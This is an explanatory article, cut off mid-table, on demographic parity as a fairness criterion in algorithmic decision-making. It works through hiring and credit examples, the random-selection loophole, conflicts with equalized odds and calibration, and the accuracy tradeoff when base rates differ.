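# Demographic parity as a fairness criterion: random selection within a group and unequal base rates between groups

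## What demographic parity requires

Demographic parity is a fairness criterion for procedures that sort people, such as hiring rounds, loan approvals, university admissions and risk assessments. A procedure meets it if the same share of each group receives the favourable outcome, whether the groups are defined by sex, race or age. Some papers call the same requirement statistical parity or independence. Demographic parity has many critics. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) criticises it but also calls it the most popular fairness metric in the literature.

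### The definition and its variants

As Hardt, Price and Srebro write it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), the requirement is

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Here Ŷ is the decision, which equals 1 for each person the procedure selects and 0 for everyone else, and A is the attribute that divides people into groups. The vertical bar means "given that". Each side of the equation is therefore one group's selection rate, the share of its members who receive the positive decision. The formula doesn't include whether anyone deserved to be selected, and most of the arguments for and against the rule start from that omission.

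Google's *Fairness* teaching pages illustrate the rule with a university that has 80 applicants from a majority group and 20 from a minority. It accepts 16 from the majority and 4 from the minority, so both selection rates are 20% and the admitted class has the same 80:20 make-up as the applicant pool. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak prove in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) that equal selection rates and a proportional make-up are the same condition.

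Real selection rates almost never match exactly, so in practice people measure how far apart they are. The software library Fairlearn offers two measures, which its guide *Fairness in Machine Learning* defines for any number of groups. The demographic parity difference is the highest selection rate minus the lowest, and the demographic parity ratio is the lowest divided by the highest. The choice between them matters when few people get selected. Rates of 40% and 37% differ by three percentage points, and so do rates of 4% and 1%, but the ratio is about 0.93 in one case and 0.25 in the other. (A ratio of 0.8 is the benchmark in the US "four-fifths rule", of which demographic parity is a stricter version, as *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) puts it.)

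Many procedures produce a score and then apply a threshold rule, selecting everyone whose score exceeds a cut-off. For scores, Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* gives a stronger version of the criterion, which requires that the same share of each group score z or higher for every cut-off z. Equal average scores are not enough. If everyone in one group scores 50, while half of the other group scores 20 and half scores 80, the averages are equal, but a cut-off of 60 selects nobody from the first group and half of the second.

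A score that meets the stronger version gives equal selection rates at any cut-off common to all groups, according to *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023). Setting a different cut-off for each group can make those rates unequal, but it can also equalise them when scores run higher in one group.

### Reading the criteria off one table

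Suppose an employer has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and suppose for now that somebody knows for certain which of them are qualified. (The groups are called A and B; the A of the formula is the attribute, not this group.)

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 50 | 30 |
| Selected | 40 | 40 |
| Selected and qualified | 36 | 24 |
| Selected but unqualified | 4 | 16 |
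| **Base rate** (qualified ÷ applicants) | 50% | 30% |
| **Selection rate** (selected ÷ applicants) | 40% | 40% |
| **True positive rate** (selected and qualified ÷ all qualified) | 72% | 80% |
| **False positive rate** (selected but unqualified ÷ all unqualified) | 8% | about 23% |
| **Precision** (selected and qualified ÷ all selected) | 90% | 60% |

The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of a group that has the outcome the procedure tries to predict. Here that outcome is being qualified; in other settings it might be repaying a loan, reoffending or having a disease. The true positive rate is a qualified applicant's chance of selection, and the false positive rate is an unqualified applicant's chance. Precision is the share of selected applicants who are qualified. A positive decision can be unwelcome, as when the task is to find high-risk people, and *Classification* warns that this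 often causes confusion.

The selections in the table meet demographic parity, since both groups have a selection rate of 40%. They fail the two criteria that Hardt and colleagues proposed as replacements. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, but the rate is 80% in group B and 72% in group A. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. These are much further apart, with an unqualified applicant from group B nearly three times as likely to be selected as one from group A. Precision also differs between the groups.

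A little arithmetic explains why the criteria come apart. A group's selection rate is a weighted average of its two error-related rates:

selection rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

Group A's selection rate is 0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.40. If the employer selected qualified and unqualified applicants from group B at the same rates as those from group A, group B's selection rate would be 0.3 × 0.72 + 0.7 × 0.08, or about 27%. Equalized odds would hold, but demographic parity would fail because a smaller share of group B's applicants is qualified.

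Bargh and colleagues prove that if two groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, the gap between their selection rates equals the gap between their base rates multiplied by the gap between the true and false positive rates. That product is zero only if the base rates are equal or the procedure selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate. So when base rates are unequal, a procedure can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds only if it predicts no better than a lottery.

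Equal opportunity on its own is easier to combine with demographic parity. In the same paper's invented mortgage example, a third of experienced workers and a tenth of young workers repay on time. A bank could satisfy both criteria by preselecting 30% of each group, including 70% of the people in each group who repay on time. However, among people who don't repay on time, the bank would preselect 10% of the experienced workers and about 26% of the young ones.

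The last basic term is calibration, which means that a given score corresponds to the same probability of the outcome in every group. If 70% of the people who score 0.7 are qualified in group A, the same must be true in group B. Calibration does not equalise error rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a calibrated score for two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%, as in the table. At every cut-off applied to both groups, the group with the higher base rate has a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate.

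Calibration also conflicts with the score version of demographic parity. The average of a calibrated score within a group equals that group's base rate, so the scores here would average 0.5 in group A and 0.3 in group B, and their distributions could not match. Yes-or-no decisions, however, can satisfy demographic parity even when they are based on a calibrated score. Suppose a perfectly calibrated score gives 0.9 to 40 people in group A, 0.6 to 40 people in group B, and less than 0.25 to everyone else. A common cut-off of 0.5 then produces exactly the table above. A lower cut-off for group B could produce the same table, and nobody can tell from the counts alone whether the score was calibrated.

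### Why the rule attracts people

Calculating selection rates requires only a count of who applied and who was chosen. The true positive rate, the false positive rate and the base rate also depend on true outcomes, which are often unknown. An employer rarely learns whether the people it turned down would have been good at the job, and a bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so they can only guess at these rates. In the tutorial *Group Fairness Metrics*, the sample code for computing selection rates takes the true outcomes as an input, but the comment beside it reads "is ignored".

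Bargh and colleagues, who work at the research centre of the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, say this is why the rule appears so often in audits and official guidance. Auditors used it in a study of checks on Dutch students' eligibility for government grants, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights asks for the comparison in its framework for assessing risk profiling. Bargh and colleagues are uneasy about this practice because groups can have equal selection rates but unequal error rates, or the reverse. They urge auditors to check whether base rates differ before drawing conclusions.

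Demographic parity also rules out disparities that can remain after a sensitive attribute, such as race or sex, is deleted from the data. Deletion often fails because other information stands in for the attribute. *Classification* gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which in the United States had a slight correlation with being female. One such clue reveals little, but a browsing history contains hundreds, and together they can identify a person's sex quite accurately. If sex helped a model predict the outcome before the deletion, the model will tend to infer it from the clues and make much the same decisions as before.

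*Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) describes an older case from St George's, a British medical school. The school built an automated screening system from the records of its human screeners, who had rejected applications with spelling and grammar mistakes. Non-native English speakers made more of these mistakes, so the system came to associate birthplace and address with rejection, and it continued to do so after the applicants' English had improved.

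Demographic parity depends only on who gets selected, so it detects a gap in selection rates however the gap arose in the data. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues reject the criterion in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), but they grant that it "neutralizes redundant encodings", their term for features that stand in for group membership. The test is crude, though, because selection rates alone can't show whether a gap comes from such a stand-in or from a real difference in qualifications.

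Researchers on educational testing had written down criteria of this kind by the early 1970s, and *Classification* describes how computer scientists later rediscovered them. Toon Calders, Faisal Kamiran and Mykola Pechenizkiy presented an early example, *Building classifiers with independency constraints*, at a data-mining workshop in 2009. They had reason to distrust their training data, either because different sources had labelled cases by different standards or because a biased process had made the original decisions. A model trained on such data reproduces the bias, so they proposed two ways to build an accurate model whose predictions are independent of a given two-valued attribute. Demographic parity thus entered machine learning largely as a way to correct for unreliable training data. Others soon built on this work. In 2013, Richard Zemel and colleagues looked for ways to transform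 data so that it no longer revealed group membership, and in 2015 Michael Feldman and colleagues tied the ratio version to US discrimination law. *Classification* adds that the rule also spread because it is often the easiest criterion to handle mathematically.

### Why base rates may appear to differ

Much of the disagreement about demographic parity concerns the second row of the table, which shows 50 qualified applicants in group A and 30 in group B. The numbers might differ for three quite different reasons.

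Measurement error between groups is a distortion in records or tests that affects one group more than another. Makhlouf and colleagues mention a system that used past spending on health services to predict future spending, although African-Americans had been spending less on those services than white patients. They also describe a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that used calls to an abuse hotline, where callers reported non-white families at a much higher rate than white families. In both cases, the label, meaning the outcome recorded in the data, may be a poor measure of what happened.

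The effect on the table can be large. Suppose the test of who is qualified overlooked 20 capable people in group B, including 12 of the 16 "unqualified" people whom the employer selected and 8 of those it rejected. Group B then has 50 qualified applicants, of whom the employer selected 36, and every figure in its column matches group A's. The procedure, which seemed to meet only demographic parity, also meets equalized odds. The error affected every rate in the table except the selection rates.

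The difference may also be real and result from earlier injustice. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, distinguish the potential people are born with from the abilities they have developed when they are assessed. They imagine two groups with equal potential to become good salespeople. Members of one group have less money, so they take odd jobs while the others do unpaid internships. When both groups apply for sales jobs, the poorer group is less qualified on average, and an accurate test will measure this difference.

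Finally, the difference may be real without anyone having been wronged. A genetic disease can be more common in one population because its members descend from a small number of founders. Other examples are contested. Hertweck and colleagues cite the view that parents who raise their children's test scores by reading them bedtime stories do nothing unjust, even if the habit is more common in some cultures than in others. Luck egalitarians would disagree, because they regard inequalities as unjust when the people affected are not responsible for them. Whether a gap belongs in this category or the previous one can depend on a theory of justice as much as on evidence.

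The causes can also be mixed in a single set of records. Hertweck and colleagues borrow an example from Reuben Binns in which women appear to have repaid loans less often than men. Lenders may have been more lenient with men who paid late, which would distort the records. Or women may more often have been single parents and found repayment harder, in which case the difference is real and has a social cause. Statistics on decisions, outcomes and group membership can't distinguish between these explanations. Hardt and colleagues prove that situations that call for different judgements of fairness can produce identical statistics of this kind, and they acknowledge that this limits their own criteria as much as demographic parity.

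Dwork and colleagues object that a decision-maker can satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly, or even at random, in the other. Hardt and colleagues also object that it forbids perfectly accurate decisions when base rates differ. For example, an employer who selected exactly the 50 qualified applicants in group A and the 30 in group B would violate it.

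## Job interviews: careful choice in one group, random choice in the other

The objection about random choice is easiest to assess when both groups have the same base rate, because unequal base rates would by themselves make the criteria conflict. Suppose 100 people from each group apply for a job, and 50 in each group are qualified. The employer has time to interview 20 from each. It reads group A's applications closely and picks 20 people, 18 of whom are qualified. It picks 20 people from group B at random.

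| | Group A, chosen carefully | Group B, drawn by lot |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 50 | 50 |
| Interviewed | 20 | 20 |
| Interviewed and qualified | 18 | about 10 |
| **Selection rate** | 20% | 20% |
| **True positive rate** | 36% | about 20% |
| **False positive rate** | 4% | about 20% |
| **Precision** | 90% | about 50% |

The 10 is an average over many draws. A single draw will usually include between 6 and 14 qualified people, and fewer than one draw in 20,000 would match group A's 18.

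Demographic parity holds exactly and the two groups are equally qualified, but a qualified applicant from group A is almost twice as likely to get an interview as one from group B. This is the random-assignment loophole, in which a procedure satisfies demographic parity while choosing some or all of a group's recipients arbitrarily.

### How much the rule leaves open

Demographic parity fixes how many people the employer chooses from each group and puts no condition on which people they are. Let r be a group's selection rate and p its base rate. The share of the group that is both selected and qualified can then lie anywhere between

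max(0, r + p − 1) and min(r, p)

The share of the group that is both selected and qualified can't exceed the share selected (r) or the share qualified (p), which sets the upper limit. The lower limit arises because unqualified people make up only 1 − p of the group, so an employer that selects more than that must take some qualified people. With a lottery, the share is r × p on average.

With r = 20% and p = 50%, the limits are 0 and 20%, so anywhere from none to all of the 20 interviewees from group B could be qualified, and precision could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. If the employer interviewed 80 of the 100 instead, between 30 and 50 of them would be qualified whatever method it used, and a lottery would give about 40. The limits are 20 people apart in both cases, but 20 is a smaller share of 80 interviewees, so precision would have to lie between 37.5% and 62.5%. Interviews for a competitive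 job are a bad case because few applicants get one. When there are fewer interviews than qualified applicants and fewer than unqualified applicants, demographic parity allows any level of precision.

Two wordings of the objection correspond to different points in this range. In one version of their paper, Hardt and colleagues describe an employer that accepts qualified applicants from one group and "unqualified individuals" from the other, which is the lower limit. In *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?* (2020), Foulds and Pan quote a version with "random individuals" instead, which is the middle. Random selection is the more realistic worry, since picking unqualified people on purpose takes as much knowledge as picking qualified ones.

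### How it can happen

Dwork and colleagues give three examples of procedures that satisfy demographic parity but that they consider blatantly unfair to individuals. In one, which they call the self-fulfilling prophecy, a decision-maker deliberately chooses unqualified members of a group to build a case against choosing from that group in future. They admit that this behaviour is senseless, but in an appendix they add a less malicious version, in which the decision-maker picks members of the group at random and accidentally creates a bad record for the group.

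If the interviews in the table are accurate, 18 of the 20 people from group A will pass and about 10 of the 20 from group B. Group B's 50% pass rate is a good estimate of its base rate because it comes from a random sample, while careful selection has inflated group A's pass rate. A manager who looks only at these results may well conclude that group B's applicants are weaker.

Dwork and colleagues say that something like this "apparently occurs" in hiring. Auditors check that certain firms interview enough minority candidates, and the firms take less care to invite the best ones, who might compete well with the other candidates. The source is a 2011 private communication from Tal Zarsky, a legal scholar, which makes the practice plausible but doesn't show how common it is.

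In the example called reduced utility, the most talented students in one group go into science and engineering and the less talented go into finance, while in the other group the most talented go into finance. An organisation acting carefully and in good faith, but unaware of this difference, looks for talent by selecting people with a background in economics. It can take equal shares of both groups and still choose the wrong people from the first. The mistake comes from ignoring group membership, because a background in economics is a sign of talent only in the second group.

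The remaining example, subset targeting, works because equal rates for a whole group don't guarantee equal rates for its parts. Dwork and colleagues imagine an advertiser that wants to reach people with AIDS, under a rule that HIV-positive people must see the advertisement at the same rate as everyone else. Among HIV-positive people, the advertiser can show it only to those with AIDS and still obey the rule. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), by Michael Kearns and colleagues, describes a more extreme case, in which a procedure selects every black man and every white woman, and nobody else. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, then men, women, black people and white people all have a selection rate of 50%, even though the rate for black women is zero.

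### Who is wronged

Qualified applicants from group B have the clearest complaint. Careful reading would have got 18 of them an interview, but the lottery selects only about 10, so about eight miss out because of their group. The employer misses out on the same eight. The qualified applicants who are interviewed may also suffer, because half of the interviewees from their group are unqualified, and a manager who knows this has a reason to discount them. Foulds and Pan describe the pattern as essentially tokenism. Unqualified applicants from group B are far more likely to be interviewed than those from group A, but they gain little from an interview they are bound to fail.

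Drawing lots is only part of the problem. If the employer drew 40 names at random from all 200, everyone would have a 20% chance of an interview, and each group would get 20 interviews on average. That would be a poor way to hire, but group B would have no more reason to complain than group A.

The philosopher John Broome argues in "Fairness" (1990) that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. A claim is a reason to give a person a good because the person is owed it. When several people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, Broome holds that giving each an equal chance is the closest substitute for giving each a share. On this account, a lottery for 20 interviews among 50 equally qualified people could be entirely fair.

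A lottery for group B alone fails Broome's test whether or not being qualified strengthens someone's claim. If it does, qualified people in group B get a 20% chance while people with an equal claim in group A get 36%. If it doesn't, all 200 applicants have equal claims, and the unqualified applicants in group A are treated worst, with a 4% chance. The single lottery for everyone fails only if qualifications strengthen claims, and then it is equally unfair to qualified people in both groups.

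An employer might answer that it owes nobody an interview, so there are no claims to satisfy. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman make a related argument in "The Algorithmic Leviathan" (2022), that an arbitrary decision doesn't normally wrong the person it affects. They are concerned about the same algorithm, or several built on the same data, shutting one person out of a wide range of opportunities. If they are right, the objection to group B's lottery has to be that only group B gets one, and the arbitrariness becomes a separate problem when many employers make the same arbitrary choices.

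If ten employers each select 20% of group B in separate random draws, someone who applies to all ten has an 89% chance of at least one interview. If all ten instead buy the same arbitrary screening rule, which passes a fixed 20% of the group, the other 80% never get an interview from any of them. Every employer satisfies demographic parity in both cases. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) considers it a practical drawback of randomised decisions that the same person can get different answers on different occasions. But that inconsistency helps someone whom a fixed rule would always reject.

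### Insufficient or unnecessary

All of these examples describe an unfair procedure that satisfies demographic parity, so they show that the rule isn't sufficient for fairness. They can't show that it's also unnecessary, which would take an example of a fair procedure that breaks the rule. Hardt and colleagues try to supply one with their other objection, which concerns perfectly accurate decisions when base rates differ.

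Dwork and colleagues seem to accept this. They call demographic parity insufficient by itself, and one of their proposals requires it. The philosopher Tim Räz goes further. His *Group Fairness* (2021) re-examines the arguments in both papers, concludes that the case against the rule is "rather weak", and argues that the rule has a distinctive role among fairness considerations. As far as the loophole goes, Räz's conclusion seems right if the rule is one requirement among several, but it is too generous if anyone proposes the rule as a complete definition of fairness. Hardt is harsher in a blog post that Foulds and Pan quote, where he calls papers fundamentally flawed if they adopt demographic parity "as a general measure of fairness".

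Foulds and Pan reject that verdict. They answer the loophole by arguing that if a model that picks unqualified people from one group is harmful, its developers can decline to build it. They also argue that no single definition can be expected to catch every kind of bad behaviour. In their view, a data scientist, and ideally representatives of the people affected, should look at what the model does and add further constraints when they find a problem. They attribute the worry about sabotage to the habits of privacy and security researchers, and they expect the vast majority of fairness interventions to be made in good faith.

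This is a decent answer for a company that checks its own hiring, but it helps an outside auditor much less. Dwork and colleagues designed their framework for a decision-maker that nobody has to trust, and the firms in Zarsky's account had an auditor who counted interviews. A firm in that position can treat a necessary condition as sufficient, because nobody checks the other conditions.

### Would an employer choose at random?

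An employer that wants good staff has a reason not to use the loophole. However many places group B gets, the employer can replace a less promising group member it has selected with a more promising one it has left out, without changing the selection rate. In the example, it can repeat this until it has selected the most promising 20, which gives it eight additional qualified interviewees. Demographic parity therefore allows careful ranking within each group, and a self-interested employer that can rank people cheaply will do so.

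But the argument assumes that the employer cares about the quality of the people it selects at the stage where the rule applies. *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (Aminian, Manshadi and Niazadeh, 2025) models hiring as a search in which interviews cost money. The employer has a rough idea of each candidate's possible value, pays to learn the true value, and can hire only a few people. Without a fairness constraint, its best policy is to give each candidate an index and work down from the highest. A candidate's index is the value of a guaranteed alternative that would leave the employer indifferent between taking it and paying to interview the candidate first.

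If the employer must hire equally from two groups, the best policy adds a fixed amount to the value of every candidate in one group and subtracts the same amount in the other. This shifts every index within a group equally, so the order within each group doesn't change. If the employer must interview equally from the two groups, the best policy instead treats interviews as cheaper for one group and more expensive for the other. Aminian and colleagues show that this can change the order within a group.

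For example, one candidate might have a 50% chance of being worth 10 to the employer, and another a 10% chance of being worth 20, with both otherwise worth nothing. If an interview costs 1.5, their indexes are 7 and 5, so the employer interviews the first candidate first. If the cost falls to 1, the indexes become 8 and 10, and the second candidate goes first. A lower interview cost therefore favours candidates with a small chance of being very valuable. Equal interview rates still change the ranking the employer would otherwise have used, even though the employer in this model isn't choosing at random or trying to evade anything.

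This suggests applying the rule to hires where possible. An employer that needs good hires from group B harms itself by inviting candidates carelessly, since a random draw leaves it only about ten qualified people to choose from. Aminian and colleagues also let the constraint cover only high-quality candidates, to avoid token interviews.

An employer can choose at random in group B without intending to. Hardt and colleagues note that the loophole "can arise naturally" when there is little or no training data for one group. A model trained almost entirely on people like those in group A may have learned patterns that don't predict performance in group B. Its scores for group B would then be close to noise, and an employer who set that group's cut-off so that 20% pass would be selecting almost at random without knowing it. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) argues more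 generally that missing data can bias predictions just as bad data can, because uncertainty makes it harder to identify equally qualified people in different groups.

In this situation, though, the lottery may be better for group B than the likely alternative. An employer that knew only the base rate would estimate that each applicant in group B had a 50% chance of being qualified. If 40 people in group A had scores above 50%, an employer choosing the 40 most promising applicants overall would interview nobody from group B. Under demographic parity, about ten qualified people from group B get an interview. The employer also gets 20 interview results from a group on which it had no data, which can help it choose better next time, provided it doesn't misread them in the way described above. Hardt and colleagues are right that the outcome is unequal, but it would be no more equal without the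 rule.

### Do other criteria close the loophole?

Equalized odds rules out using a lottery only for group B. If the true and false positive rates in group A are 36% and 4%, group B's must be too, which means interviewing 18 qualified and 2 unqualified people from that group. This is compatible with demographic parity here because the base rates are equal.

The lottery for everyone still satisfies equalized odds, because it gives qualified and unqualified applicants in both groups the same 20% chance. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that decisions made without looking at any data satisfy their criterion trivially. They rely on the decision-maker's wish for accuracy to rule out such decisions, much as a defender of demographic parity relies on the employer's wish for good staff. But unlike demographic parity, equalized odds doesn't let an employer be careless with group B unless it is equally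 careless with group A, which gives it a reason to improve.

Equal opportunity, the weaker criterion, does allow a lottery for one group. The employer could choose its 20 people from group A as before and draw 36 names at random from group B. About 18 of those 36 would be qualified, so the true positive rate would be 36% in both groups, but precision would still be 90% in group A and 50% in group B. Requiring demographic parity as well would rule this out, because when base rates are equal, equal selection rates and equal true positive rates make the false positive rates equal too.

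*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a recruiting study, uses a measure it calls conditional demographic parity, which compares selection rates only among CVs that count as qualified. This detects the original lottery more directly. In the example, the rates would be 20% and 36%, a ratio of about 0.56. If "qualified" refers to the true outcome, this is the same comparison as equal opportunity. But somebody has to decide which CVs count as qualified, and if all of them do, the measure is the same as ordinary demographic parity.

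An employer can sabotage group B even under equalized odds. Suppose 25 of the 50 qualified people in each group are outstanding and 25 are barely good enough. The employer interviews 18 outstanding people from group A and 18 barely qualified people from group B, plus two unqualified people from each. Every rate in the table now matches, but group B's interviewees will still lose when the employer compares finalists. Calibration can also be satisfied without treating group B carefully. A score that gives everyone in group B exactly 50% is perfectly calibrated for that group, but the employer can only use it to choose among them at random. According to Räz's later work, his 2021 paper makes the general point that people can game both equalized odds and calibration.

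Subset targeting needs a different remedy, and the obvious one is to check more subgroups. Kearns and colleagues require demographic parity across a large family of subgroups defined by combinations of protected attributes. They prove that finding a badly treated subgroup is about as hard as the standard learning problem of predicting the decisions from those attributes somewhat better than a trivial guess. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes this as hard in the worst case but manageable with ordinary machine-learning methods. It also reports later experiments in which common fairness algorithms often satisfied the constraint for each attribute separately but substantially violated it for combinations. Subgroup checks would expose the procedure that excludes black women but not group B's lottery, because a random draw gives every part of group B the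 same chance.

### Comparing individuals

Dwork and colleagues' own alternative is individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar people. It needs a distance between any two applicants, from 0 for people who are alike in every way that matters for the task to 1 for people who are completely different. Writing M(x) for the probabilities of each outcome for person x, the condition is

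D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where d is the distance between the people and D is the distance between their probabilities. For a yes-or-no decision, this can simply mean that two people's chances may differ by no more than the distance between them. If all qualified applicants are at distance 0 from one another, chances of 36% in group A and 20% in group B break the condition.

Individual fairness has loopholes too, as Räz (2022) shows in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*. Giving everyone the same low score satisfies it, since no two people are treated differently. Transforming a fair set of scores also keeps it fair by this criterion, as long as the gap between any two people never grows. One such transformation, a "folding map", reverses the order of scores inside a chosen band and shifts all scores above the band down.

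With a band from 60 to 80, a score of 60 stays at 60, 70 becomes 50, and 80 becomes 40. Scores above 80 drop by 40 points, so 100 becomes 60. No two people have moved further apart. But if most of group B scored between 60 and 80, its best applicants now rank below its weaker ones. So the criterion permits the self-fulfilling prophecy it was supposed to prevent. The same arithmetic works if the numbers are percentage chances of an interview, as in Dwork and colleagues' version of the condition.

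The attack also lowers the scores of people above the band, so it is worthwhile only if the attacker doesn't mind hurting them or if the groups are distributed very unevenly over the scores. It is easier if the attacker can choose how the distance between people is measured. If the data identify each person uniquely, and the chosen distance treats any two different people as completely unlike, then every possible procedure satisfies the condition. Räz adds that group criteria would stop some of these manoeuvres. For example, shifting everybody's score down to push group B below a cut-off may violate demographic parity. Each kind of criterion can therefore detect abuses that the other misses, which is a reason to use both.

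### Combining the two

Dwork and colleagues combine demographic parity with individual fairness in what they call "fair affirmative action". They first show that simply imposing both conditions fails when the groups are very different. In their example, a lender has a better and a worse loan advertisement. Nearly all members of a small minority have low credit scores, while most of the majority have high ones. Demographic parity requires the minority to see the better advertisement as often as the majority does. Individual fairness then requires the same for majority members with low scores, since they resemble the minority. As a result, everybody must have the same chance of seeing each advertisement, regardless of credit score.

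So they keep demographic parity, and they keep similar treatment within each group, but they relax it between groups. On its own that would not be enough. Group B's lottery treats everyone in group B alike, and it satisfies demographic parity, so it would pass. What excludes it is an extra step that ties each member of one group to similar members of the other:

1. Match each person in group B to one or more people in group A, in proportions that add up to 1. The matches must cover group A evenly, similar people in group B must get similar matches, and the total distance between matched people must be as small as possible.
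2. Choose interview chances for group A that serve the employer's aims as well as possible while treating similar people similarly. The employer's gains and losses from group B can count here too, through the matches.
3. Give each person in group B the average chance of the people they are matched to.

In the interview example, the 50 qualified people in group B match the 50 qualified people in group A, and the unqualified people in each group match too. If qualified people in group A have a 36% chance of an interview and unqualified people have a 4% chance, the same chances apply in group B, and the employer can expect to interview 18 qualified people from each group. The employer no longer chooses from group B without regard to qualifications, and the two groups' selection rates remain equal.

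The method is meant for groups that differ. If only 30 people in group B are qualified, they are still matched with qualified people in group A and get a 36% chance. The 70 unqualified people are matched with the 50 unqualified people in group A and the 20 remaining qualified ones. Because these 70 are all alike, they share the matches equally, and each gets a chance of about 13%, compared with 4% for an unqualified person in group A. Group B's selection rate is still 20%. Dwork and colleagues prove that departures from similar treatment between the groups are, on average, no larger than the average distance between matched people, which was zero when the base rates were equal.

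The method doesn't cover overlapping protected groups, such as women and ethnic minorities, which its inventors leave for future work. It also needs a trustworthy measure of the distance between applicants, and they describe justifying one as among the most challenging parts of their approach. Relaxing the comparison between groups helps when people can compare applicants within each group but are less sure how to compare them across groups. It doesn't help an employer that can't tell group B's applicants apart. With no distance between them, each would be matched equally with everyone in group A and get the same 20% chance, as in the lottery.

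## Consumer credit: what equal approval rates cost when repayment rates differ

The loophole depends on a decision-maker who chooses carelessly in one group, but the other objection, from Hardt and colleagues, applies even to one who never makes a mistake. Suppose a bank knew exactly which applicants would repay and lent only to them. If 80% of group A and 60% of group B would repay, the bank's approval rates would also be 80% and 60%, which would violate demographic parity.

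Hardt and colleagues consider the bank's decisions hardly discriminatory, because they match what actually happens. They also object that demographic parity wastes much of a prediction's usefulness. This objection concerns applicants as well as the bank's money, because obeying the rule requires this bank to refuse somebody who would have repaid or lend to somebody who will default, solely because of that person's group.

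### How many mistakes the rule requires

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a minimum for these mistakes. The argument takes four steps.

1. A bank can make two kinds of mistake in a group: it can lend to people who default, and it can refuse people who would repay. Its error rate is the share of the group in the first position plus the share in the second.
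2. The approval rate minus the repayment rate equals the first share minus the second, because each bad loan adds one approval and each refusal of a good borrower removes one.
3. The difference between two shares can't be larger than their sum. The error rate in a group is therefore at least the distance between its approval rate and its repayment rate.
4. Under demographic parity, both groups have the same approval rate. One number can't be close to two numbers that are far apart, so its distances from the two repayment rates add up to at least the gap between them.

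With r for the common approval rate and p for each group's repayment rate, this gives

error in A + error in B ≥ |p(A) − r| + |r − p(B)| ≥ |p(A) − p(B)|

For repayment rates of 80% and 60%, the two error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more. A bank with perfect knowledge and 100 applicants from each group can choose where the mistakes fall:

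| Approval rate in both groups | Mistakes in group A | Mistakes in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Refuses 20 people who would repay | None |
| 70% | Refuses 10 people who would repay | Lends to 10 people who default |
| 80% | None | Lends to 20 people who default |

Any approval rate between 60% and 80% leads to 20 mistakes, and a rate outside that range leads to more. At 50%, for instance, the bank would refuse 30 good borrowers in group A and 10 in group B.

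Under demographic parity, this minimum cost applies to every method of prediction, so better data can't reduce it. A perfect predictor automatically satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds, however, so a lender under either of those rules can reduce the cost of compliance by predicting better.

Zhao and Gordon also cover lenders that only come close to parity, for which the minimum falls by one point for each point of difference between the approval rates. If the bank in the example approved 80% of group A and 64% of group B, the ratio of the approval rates would be 0.8 and the minimum would be four mistakes.

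The result gives both groups equal weight, whatever their size. If group B makes up a tenth of applicants and the bank approves 80% of everyone, only 2% of its decisions are wrong. A fifth of the decisions about group B are mistakes, but a manager who looks at overall accuracy would barely notice them.

The theorem also sets a minimum for total mistakes, not for the additional mistakes that the rule causes. Lenders already make many mistakes, so they may be able to equalise approval rates partly by making different mistakes rather than more. Zhao and Gordon's experiment illustrates this. They used records from the 1994 US census to predict who earned at least $50,000 a year, as 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women did. They first trained an ordinary neural network. Then they added a second network, trained to predict each person's sex from the first network's internal features, and penalised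 the first network when those predictions were correct.

| Weight on the penalty | Gap in selection rates | Overall error rate | Sum of the two groups' error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 points | 15.7% | 27.5 points |
| 1 | 11.3 points | 16.2% | 28.6 points |
| 5 | 3.2 points | 16.6% | 29.5 points |
| 50 | 2.8 points | 20.1% | 36.0 points |

Narrowing the gap from 18.9 points to 3.2 raised the overall error rate by less than one point. Narrowing it by another 0.4 points raised the error rate by 3.5 points. Zhao and Gordon present the results as confirmation of the tradeoff, and error does rise throughout, but the small initial increase is at least as interesting. The ordinary network's errors already added up to more than the theoretical minimum of 19.7 points, so the theorem alone couldn't predict how much the rule would reduce accuracy.

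### The credit-score study

A simple count of mistakes treats a bad loan and a lost customer as equally costly, which a lender would not do. Hardt and colleagues assigned a cost to each in a study of 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk scores from 2003, taken from a Federal Reserve report to Congress. The scores range from 300 to 850. The study divides people into four groups (Asian, black, Hispanic and white non-Hispanic) and counts a person as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account in the following 18 to 24 months.

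The hypothetical lender breaks even on borrowers with an 82% chance of not defaulting, which corresponds to a credit score of 620, a common cut-off for prime loans. A default therefore costs it about 4.6 times (82/18) what a good loan earns. Hardt and colleagues worked out the most profitable way for this lender to obey each of five rules.

| Rule | How the lender sets its cut-offs | Share of maximum profit |
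|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | A separate cut-off for each group, at the score where 82% of its members don't default | 100% |
| Race-blind | One cut-off for everyone, at the score where 82% of people overall don't default | 99.3% |
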